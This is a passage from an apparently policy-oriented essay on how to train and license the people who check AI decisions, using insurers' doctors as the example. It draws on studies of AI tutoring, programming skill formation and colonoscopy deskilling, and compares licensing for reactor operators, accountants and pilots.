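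But the right to sign is valuable only if qualified signers are scarce. An insurer that can meet the rule with reviews lasting 1.2 seconds needs only two doctors for ten million decisions, and many already qualified doctors would want the job. The insurance laws that let the insurer decide how long a review lasts therefore support training much less than a rule that limits how many files a doctor can handle.

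The rule also leaves trainees with little to offer in exchange for their training. The prospect of a well-paid job makes a junior willing to work longer for less, but the employer benefits only if the junior can do something useful that AI cannot. Juniors might once have prepared files for the senior's review, but AI now does that. A rule could help by letting trainees carry out part of the required review under a licensed person who answers for it. They would then learn by doing work that the insurer could not legally automate. Rules that require supervised practice, or public money that pays for it, could have a similar effect.

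Even when training is worthwhile for a profession as a whole, each firm may leave it to others. An insurer that employs one in twenty of the country's reviewing doctors pays the full cost of training another, but gets only about a twentieth of the benefit if that doctor can work for any insurer. Roberts and Wilkins argue in *The training crisis* (2026) that this is happening in law, where every kind of organisation draws on a supply of trained lawyers that AI is cutting off at its source.

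In the simplest version of Friebel and colleagues' model, hiring juniors this year doesn't affect a firm's profits next year, because the firm can always hire seniors from the market. But if the seniors it trained are more productive there than outsiders, the firm promotes only from within, and a hiring freeze reduces its future value. Some managers do think this far ahead. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", arguing that ten years later nobody would have learned anything.

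An insurer's doctor has some knowledge of this kind, such as how the insurer's coverage rules work and where its software tends to go wrong. But most of the job is medical judgement, which the doctor can take to any other insurer.

Garicano suggests training consortiums in which competing firms share the cost of training people whom any of them may hire. But a firm that refused to join could still hire the graduates, and it could offer them higher pay with the money it saved.

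## Training overseers with AI tutors and simulators

Once AI does the routine work, trainees have nothing to practise on, even if the cost of training is shared. Employers could give them exercises designed only to teach, which AI can make cheap to produce.

Rousse and Scapini call their version "AI-calibrated apprenticeship". A novice accountant would still do some reconciliations (checks that two sets of records agree) by hand. The novice would also compare AI output with known examples, diagnose its failures, and hear from an experienced colleague why a particular output was or wasn't good enough. The employer would keep a library of past AI failures and give novices small assignments with real consequences. Rousse and Scapini expect novices to see far more cases this way than traditional apprentices do, but they have not tested the idea.

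For an insurer's doctor, training could begin with old files whose correct answers the insurer already knows. Some of the AI's drafts would contain planted errors. After each decision, the software would show the trainee what they had missed and where the evidence was in the file. The trainee would then move to real files under a supervisor, who would check every decision at first and fewer later. Before signing alone, the trainee would have to pass a test without AI help.

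A simulator can give trainees many examples of errors that are rare in real work. The doctor in the earlier example, who reviews 50 files a day and sees one wrong draft every ten working days, would need nearly nine years to see 200. If one simulated draft in five were wrong, the same doctor would see 200 in a month. But a trainee who gets used to that rate may overturn too many sound drafts in real work. The simulator would therefore have to lower the error rate before the trainee moved on, which would make the later practice much slower because errors would appear less often.

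### Hints and answers

AI can teach some subjects reasonably well. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise maths with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The two groups given hints did not differ significantly in how much they learned, but with about 91 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

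AI tutors' mistakes may also be a smaller problem than they used to be. The assessment company No More Marking discusses a trial in which an AI tutor made errors in 0.14% of its messages. The trial's results did not include an error rate for human tutors.

How a tutor helps seems to matter more. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students practised maths with a plain chat version of GPT-4, a tutor version, or only their notes and textbook. Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the plain version than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam taken without any help, students who had practised with the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without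 AI.

The researchers told the tutor to give hints but not the answer, and supplied it with teachers' notes on common mistakes, according to the education website Edutopia. Without these safeguards, students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The researchers added both safeguards at once, so the experiment cannot show which one prevented the harm.

But students who practised with the safeguards did no better in the exam than those who practised the ordinary way, despite a 127% improvement during practice. An employer who judged trainees by their work with AI would learn very little about what they could do alone.

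A more capable model may not change this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the lessons rarely needed more than the older model could do. Both models are now out of date, but a more capable tutor can still give students the answers.

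### Programmers learning a new library

An experiment on programmers came closer to professional training. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who already used Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

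The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. Both the paper and a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, put it at 17. The assistant did not save significant time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain errors in code. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them to debug. Finding errors is the overseer's job, so this result is evidence against training overseers only by having them work with AI.

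Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
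| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand the library did at least as well as the average person without AI. Those who had it do their debugging were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been keener or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later.

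Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more damage than this chat assistant because a user can hand an agent the work without thinking of a question, but their experiment did not test this.

### Keeping AI out of the final test

Trainees may use AI even when they are told not to. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. A trainee whose job depends on the result has more reason to cheat than these participants did, so an employer would have to supervise the test.

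Making help slightly harder to get might discourage people from relying on it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles and could request AI help only in the second phase. They asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was unavailable. This may be only because people who found the puzzles hard asked more often. Still, a simulator could require trainees to write down their own answer before it gave them a hint.

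*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also offers some evidence on what happens when people know that they will be tested without AI. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a style of practice associated with AI use. A stronger tendency towards this style went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made the rosters for two major contests that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI style tended to perform better without AI.

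The researchers think this is because qualifying for these contests takes skill, so people who use AI to practise get in and those who use it to avoid practising do not. If so, the contests select good learners but do not necessarily create them, and an insurer that needed ten qualified reviewers might have to train many more.

### Deskilling among experienced doctors

A reviewer who passes the test may later lose the skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

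*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. The clinics used the software on some days but not others. Doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

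But Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and their total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The result held after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could still have affected it. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

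Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. This difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, either the software did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or something unrelated to AI lowered detection on all days. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation and finds no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

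A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
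|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the group's final results were about the same as its first. The trial therefore found no lasting gain or loss of skill in this group from working with AI, though it could have missed a modest one because some of these doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

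The Polish and Norwegian results do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is removed. The Polish case is probably more relevant to employers, because a hospital that adopts AI will usually keep it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years of AI use at a Japanese centre that installed it in half its examination rooms. Across 4,712 examinations, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. The doctors also gained ordinary experience over the three years, which could have hidden some deskilling.

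In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), critics pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the examinations without AI. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching did not account for. But the same problem could affect insurance reviewers, who might catch many small errors and overlook the few that would seriously hurt a patient. A test with planted errors should therefore count the serious ones separately.

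Losing some skills may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. But if the AI helps patients, switching it off in routine work deprives some of them of that help, which is a reason to prefer simulation.

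Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said their study was hypothesis-generating and called for better trials. They also noted that heavy automation has weakened airline pilots' manual skills.

### Training programmes in practice

Some hospitals already train doctors with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI detection to those who had learned without it. The doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. This is more encouraging than the Norwegian result, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

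The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely, which covers doctors' aversion to algorithms as well as the software itself. Uri Kopylov helped write it, but he and Asaf Levartovsky warned in another letter about the Polish study that such guidelines rest on little evidence. They want trainees to have regular sessions without AI, formal assessments of competence, and teaching on the growths that AI tends to miss.

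Outside medicine, Rousse and Scapini describe how the furniture retailer IKEA retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior-design advisers when an AI assistant took over routine enquiries. A large employer will evidently pay for retraining that leads to a service it can sell. But these workers learned to advise customers, not to check the assistant's answers. An insurer earns nothing extra from a reviewer who catches more wrongful refusals.

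### Whether oversight can be taught directly

An overseer may not need every skill of the person who used to do the work. Maya, the accountant in Rousse and Scapini's case, caught errors in the output of code that she could not have written. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, and expect remembering the details of a programming language to matter less as AI improves. They consider reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts behind it more important for supervising AI. A course could teach these skills directly, without the years that juniors used to spend on production.

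Long experience doesn't fully protect people from automation bias either, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed. Experienced people might therefore benefit as much as novices from practice in checking AI.

The reply is that checking depends on knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. Maya noticed the errors because she already knew restaurant accounting. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills needed to step in when it fails. They add that even experienced software developers rely too heavily on AI agents when using an unfamiliar programming language. A course in evaluating AI output did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output, though they might have done worse without the course.

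Present evidence favors the reply, but it does not show that trainees need years of routine work. The programmers who worked without AI became better at debugging in about half an hour, because they had to solve problems themselves. A simulator could provide many such problems, but it prepares people less well for errors that nobody has thought to include, and when an insurer replaces its AI model, the new one may fail in different ways. Trainees would also need some contact with real patients and surgeons, since a simulated file contains only what its designer put there.

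None of these studies tested whether someone trained mainly with AI can catch an AI's serious errors in real work. The maths exam and the Trio quiz measured what people could do alone, shortly after practising. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors could find growths without AI, not whether they noticed the AI's mistakes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while companies' records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they have learned.

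An insurer could run the missing experiment by training one group of reviewers mainly on simulators and another mainly through supervised work. Suppose the first group catches 65% of wrong drafts and the second 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the insurer would need to test each group on about 325 wrong drafts, or more if individual reviewers vary a lot. If 2 real drafts in 1,000 are wrong, each group would have to review more than 160,000 files, and the insurer would have to find out which drafts were wrong. If the insurer instead planted errors in 2 of every 100 files, each group would need to review only about 16,000, which 20 reviewers could finish in a little over three weeks. Training the two groups would take much longer, perhaps years, and the insurer might have changed its AI system several times by then.

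## How licensing regimes keep roles filled and trainees practising

An insurer that doubts whether simulators can train its reviewers could keep the old apprenticeship, in which trainees do real work under a qualified doctor, even where AI could do it more cheaply. Few employers would choose to pay for this, but the law already requires something similar in several professions, and some also have rules that keep qualified people in practice.

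A professional licence usually has five parts:

- The reserved act is the work that only licence holders may do.
- The entry examination tests whether a candidate knows enough to start.
- Supervised practice is real work that a trainee does under a qualified person who answers for it.
- Renewal tests check that licence holders have kept their skills.
- Discipline allows a regulator to suspend or remove the licence.

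The US insurance laws reserve one act, refusing care on medical grounds, mostly for people who already have a medical licence. The other four parts come from medicine, and nobody designed them with AI in mind. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that a licensed professional who doesn't understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. A medical licence does not assure patients that a doctor has this understanding, because the licensing examinations do not test whether the doctor can catch an AI system's errors.

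The table compares four licensed roles in the United States. All four have an entry examination and a regulator that can discipline people.

| Role | Reserved act | Practice required first | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Practising medicine independently | Residency, usually three to five years | Continuing education in most states |
| Reactor operator | Operating a reactor's controls | Several years' related experience, then training at the plant | Operating test every year, written examination every two years |
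| Certified public accountant | Signing an audit opinion | One or two years' work that a qualified accountant verifies | Continuing education |
| Airline co-pilot | Flying passengers as second pilot | Usually 1,500 hours of flying | Regular simulator tests and medical examinations |

### Residency and public money

American doctors generally must complete a residency after medical school before they can practise independently. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025) describes residency as an intensive full-time job in which trainees treat patients under experienced doctors and gradually work more independently. About 158,000 people were in residency in 2023–24. They earn a fraction of what they will earn later, so their work covers part of the cost of their training, as in the apprenticeship bargain that Garicano and Rayo model. The federal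 government contributes about $29 billion a year towards the training.

Medicare provides most of this money, an estimated $21.2 billion in 2023. Medicare pays hospitals in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* (2025). A direct payment covers Medicare's share of salaries, supervision and administration. Medicare calculates it by multiplying the hospital's average number of residents over three years by a fixed amount per resident and by Medicare patients' share of inpatient days. A hospital with 100 residents, a fixed amount of $130,000 and a Medicare share of 40% would receive $5.2 million a year.

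The indirect payment, which is larger, raises the price Medicare pays for each patient's stay, because teaching hospitals cost more to run and residents may order extra tests while they learn. Together, the two payments come to roughly $175,000 a year for each resident Medicare supports. Medicare's advisory commission has found that the indirect payments could be up to twice what the evidence justifies.

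These payments reduce the poaching problem that Becker described, because the hospital gets the money whether or not the doctor stays. An insurer that later hires the doctor to review refusals has paid for none of this training, except perhaps through the prices it pays teaching hospitals.

Medicare's payments might also continue if AI automated residents' work. Medicare does not deduct the money that residents earn or save for the hospital, which critics consider a flaw, so a hospital would still receive the subsidy if its residents had little useful work left. But it would lose the value of their labour. Many hospitals train more residents than Medicare will support and pay for the extra ones themselves, and they would have less reason to do so if AI did the work.

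Medicine has too few funded residency places for the people who want to enter, because Congress limited most hospitals to the number of residents they trained in 1996. Thousands of eligible applicants fail to find a residency each year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal bill would add 14,000 medical residency slots*. In 2021 Congress authorised 1,000 more places, the first increase since it set that limit. GAO's *Graduate Medical Education* (2025) reports that Medicare had allocated 600 of them by September 2025, and that only about half of the 393 hospitals that applied had received any. GAO expects all 1,000 to cost about $1.8 billion over nine years. A bill in Congress would add 14,000 places by 2032.

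States have responded to the shortage by changing who may practise. At least nine have created licences for doctors who trained and worked abroad but did not complete a US residency. Eleven let medical graduates who have not completed a residency treat patients as "associate physicians", under a licensed doctor's supervision but outside the system that accredits and subsidises residencies.

Public money also doesn't ensure that hospitals train the specialists needed to oversee AI. Hospitals mostly choose which specialties to train based on their own staffing needs. A hospital that expected AI to read most of its scans could train fewer radiologists and more surgeons without losing its subsidy. Mansell and Schwartzman (2026) argue in *More doctors where they're needed* that the nearly 40-year-old subsidy formula already puts rural and primary care training at a disadvantage. A subsidy meant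 to produce overseers would have to specify the kind of training it pays for.

### Reactor operators

Nuclear reactor operators are the closest existing match to people who oversee AI. Operators spend much of their time watching instruments, following procedures and testing equipment that usually works, but they must also act correctly in emergencies that most will never see outside a simulator.

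In a 1982 law, passed three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US reactors, to set rules for training reactor operators. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* requires simulator training, operating tests on simulators, and further examinations for people who already have a licence. The commission says applicants need several years of related experience and extensive training in classrooms, on simulators and on the job before they can qualify.

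The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) changed its rules to let applicants meet part of the experience requirement on a simulator modelled on their own plant instead of on the reactor itself. A reactor that runs steadily gives trainees few chances to start it up or shut it down, just as a reliable AI system gives reviewers few errors to catch.

The regulation, in the version FindLaw publishes, requires qualified operators to keep practising. They must carry out some control exercises every year and others every two years, and may use a simulator for any they do not perform at the plant. An operator who has not worked at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a calendar quarter must spend 40 hours on duty under supervision before taking over the controls again. By contrast, an insurer's reviewer who spent a year in management could return to signing refusals immediately.

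The plant pays for all this for two strong reasons. First, an operator's licence is valid only at the plant for which the Commission issued it. A rival that hires the operator has to retrain them and get them a new licence, so the skill is much closer to the firm-specific kind that Becker thought employers would pay for. Second, the plant cannot legally run without enough licensed people. A plant with one reactor generally needs two operators and two senior operators on each shift while it is running, which comes to about 35,000 hours a year, or 23 people working 1,500 hours each. If the plant ran short of them, it would have to shut down, and a large reactor can sell roughly $1 million of electricity a day.

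Unlike the insurance laws, this staffing rule ties the number of operators to how long the reactor runs. A plant still needs as many operators if each one makes decisions faster or if the equipment becomes more reliable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also separates writing the examinations from approving them. A plant may draft its own, and the Commission's *Final 2025 Supporting Statement 10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses* (2025) lists the quality of these drafts among the things the agency reviews, along with operators' medical conditions and continuing training. A similar arrangement would suit insurers, which know their own software best but have an incentive to set an easy test.

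The comparison has limits. Engineers understand a reactor well enough to build an accurate simulator of it, and the plant may operate for decades. An insurer may replace its AI model every few months, which could leave its simulator out of date. It is also hard to say how much the operators' training contributes to safety. US reactors have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but their equipment and procedures also improved over that period.

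### Accountants and the 150-hour rule

In accountancy, candidates have had to pay for a requirement that does little for them. For many years, almost every US state required certified public accountants to complete 150 semester hours of college study. A bachelor's degree usually takes 120, so the rule added about a year of tuition and lost wages. Candidates also had to pass a national exam and generally work for a year under a qualified accountant.

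Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compared states that adopted the 150-hour rule at different times. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, discouraging strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under it did no better in the labour market than those who qualified without it. Employers should have noticed if the extra year had taught much of value, although career success is an imperfect measure of how well someone audits accounts.

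The number of people taking the examination for the first time fell from about 48,000 in 2016 to about 30,000 in 2022. The 2016 figure is unusually high because many candidates hurried to start before the examination changed in 2017. The rule can't explain the whole decline, since most states had adopted it long before. Starting salaries in finance and technology had become more attractive, which made an unpaid fifth year of college harder to justify.

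States then loosened the rule. Ohio passed a law in January 2025 that lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of work experience and the same examination. The law took effect in January 2026. More than twenty states had passed similar laws by the end of 2025, and others were considering them.

The new route to an accounting licence replaces a year in the classroom with a second year of paid work. That is probably a better way to learn judgement, and it moves much of the cost from the candidate to the employer. But employers will provide the second year only if they have work for a junior accountant. Juniors have traditionally matched invoices to payments and checked that records agree, which AI can increasingly do. The states have made the profession rely more on supervised practice at a time when AI is making it less profitable for firms to offer.

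### The 1,500-hour rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Families of the victims campaigned for stricter standards, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that led to a new requirement for co-pilots. Since 2013, co-pilots at US passenger airlines have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously they could start with about 250. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation courses with 1,000 or 1,250.

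Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assessed the rule and could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. Supporters, including the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, point to the safety record since 2010, which has been far better than in the decades before. But the same law also improved stall-recovery training and led to new limits on pilots' working hours, and nobody has been able to separate the effect of the 1,500-hour requirement from that of these other changes.

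The required flying hours also need not resemble an airline pilot's job. Many candidates borrow money for their first few hundred hours, then build up the rest by teaching beginners in small aircraft. This supplies instructors for new trainees. But an instructor who flies around the same airfield in good weather learns little about managing an automated jet with another pilot. European airlines can recruit co-pilots with a multi-crew licence, which requires at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators that reproduce an airliner's cockpit.

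Smaller US airlines complained that the rule caused a shortage of pilots. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own training academy start with 750 hours, and the FAA refused. The shortage led several regional airlines to raise co-pilots' pay sharply that year, as one would expect from the accountability argument. It also led airlines to cut flights to some smaller towns, which left some passengers with no flight.

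A regulator that applied the same rule to AI overseers might require 1,500 hours of reviewing files. That would be easy to check and would keep trainees employed, but a trainee could spend most of those hours agreeing with correct drafts. If each file took six minutes and the AI was wrong 2 times in 1,000, the trainee would see only about 30 wrong drafts in 1,500 hours.

### Flight engineers and second pilots

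Until the 1980s, many large airliners had a third person in the cockpit, the flight engineer, who monitored and adjusted the engines, fuel, electrical power and other systems. Flight engineers needed a licence. When new aircraft began to do most of this work automatically, manufacturers wanted them certified for two pilots.

ALPA objected in 1980 when the FAA approved a new version of the DC-9 for a crew of two. President Reagan appointed a task force, which had 120 days to decide whether this aircraft and the next generation of jets needed a third crew member. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) report in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that supporters of a third member wanted another person to look for traffic and share the work if a pilot became ill or several things went wrong at once. Opponents replied that the systems were reliable, and that a person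 with too little to do would get bored and distract the others.

The task force concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9 safely and that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same view about the designs of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Smaller two-pilot jets had been flying since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42% of scheduled passenger departures. Their safety record was at least as good as that of jets with three crew members. Members of the task force also flew as observers and examined the pilot workload tests. They found that distractions were a problem, but thought airlines should remove them instead of adding a person.

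The role of flight engineer disappeared even though it required a licence. The law required a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew was large enough for safe operation, and once machines did the engineer's work, two people were enough. The change took decades because airlines kept using flight engineers in older aircraft until they retired those aircraft.

Manufacturers have since proposed going further with "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other slept. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on those flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

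Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that a pilot usually notices within about 90 seconds if a colleague has become incapacitated, and can ask questions if the signs are unclear. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as good at detecting incapacitation, especially when it is partial. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the choice until the other pilot came back.

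A sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for one who is awake. People may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiments, the woken pilot was not supposed to act or help with decisions during a 15-minute recovery period, but most participants found this rule hard to follow. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots would have only about 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they could no longer think usefully. The pilot at the controls might also need to use the toilet while the other is asleep.

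These findings do not show that two pilots will always be necessary. At least one of the experiments had few participants, and manufacturers did not give the researchers details of some systems intended to support a lone pilot. EASA may still allow reduced crews, but new "smart cockpit" technology will first have to prove its benefits in aircraft with two pilots. The agency had planned to decide in 2027, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It is also preparing rules for more advanced AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes an agency paper from June 2026 that covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

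A training requirement can replace a second person only if somebody checks that the training took place. Certain older Cessna Citation business jets normally need two pilots, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA withdrew these exemptions in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. An automatically generated summary published with the article adds that some training records were false, and that single-pilot flights had twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights. By October the FAA was reportedly willing to consider another route back to single-pilot flying, with extra training and perhaps changes to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

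The flight engineer's job disappeared because machines could eventually do most of its tasks, while the second pilot's job has lasted because it includes checking another person's decisions and taking over from them. An insurer's doctor who only compares the AI's draft with the file is in the flight engineer's position, since a second AI system may soon do that as well or better. A doctor who phones the surgeon for information missing from the file is closer to the second pilot. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor is checking software, which doesn't get tired or ill as a human pilot does.

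The second pilot's seat is also where future captains learn. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues that a two-pilot crew improves learning as well as safety. An airline that flew with one pilot would save a salary, but it would have to find another way to train pilots to fly alone. EASA's test compares the safety of today's operations, so EASA could approve a smaller crew without fully settling how future captains would be trained.

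### What licensing buys and what it costs

Licensing everyone who oversees AI would restrict who can do the work. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied the effects of licensing in other occupations, using those that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced the number of people employed. Customers valued licensed services more, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Higher wages offset only about 60% of what workers spent on the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the combined gains of workers and customers from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

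This result applies to occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses doctors, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a state stopped licensing them. The result suggests that licensing AI overseers could easily do more harm than good, but not that it necessarily would.

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared US states and cities that introduced midwife licensing laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, and basic hygiene could prevent fatal infections, so even a simple requirement could make a large difference.

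Evidence from modern occupations is less favourable. In *Occupational Licensing* (2015), the White House reviewed a dozen studies of stricter licensing, only two of which found better quality. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where people hire electricians, plumbers and other tradespeople. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly any to whether someone was licensed. Where licensing was stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition, but customers were no more satisfied.

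A patient whose insurer refuses an operation is more like a mother in 1910 than a customer on that website, because the patient cannot choose the reviewer, see ratings of their past decisions or easily tell whether this one is right. This is a reason for some outside guarantee of competence. But the midwives' licence worked because people knew which practices killed mothers and could teach midwives to avoid them. Nobody has yet shown which training makes a reviewer better at catching an AI system's serious errors, so a licence introduced now could end up like the 150-hour rule.

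### Whether professions use safety to protect income

Economists have long suspected that professions support licensing because it keeps out competitors, as Milton Friedman argued about American doctors in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). AI strengthens this suspicion, because a rule requiring a professional to sign off on decisions can preserve the job after the professional has stopped improving them.

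Both sides in the dispute over cockpit crews make accusations of this kind. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*. The unions also have their own interest. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that they welcomed EASA's delay out of concern for job security as well as safety.

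In 1981, McLucas and colleagues rejected both the claim that supporters of three-person crews cared only about jobs and the claim that supporters of two-person crews cared only about profit. They argued that unnecessary crew could ruin the airlines that pilots worked for, and that crashes would destroy the manufacturers' business. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. A person can therefore sincerely believe that their job is needed and be wrong.

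A better reply is that independent investigators can test the claim. Pilots' unions had jobs at stake in both 1981 and the present dispute, but their interests alone did not determine what investigators found. The American task force rejected the case for a third crew member, while the European researchers found good reasons to keep the second.

This reply works in aviation because regulators ask what each person contributes and can test it in a simulator. Insurers and doctors will have no such test of their competing claims until regulators require one, which could use planted errors.

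### What a licence for AI overseers could borrow

Several features of the reactor operators' licence would work for AI overseers even if the old junior jobs disappeared. A regulator could fix the number of reviewers on duty for a given volume of refusals. It could approve an insurer's simulator examination, require reviewers to repeat it each year, and send those who had been away back to supervised work. It could also tie the licence to a particular AI system, which would encourage the insurer to pay for training because rivals could not immediately use it. But reviewers whose licence was worth little elsewhere would find it harder to change jobs and might hesitate to challenge their employer.

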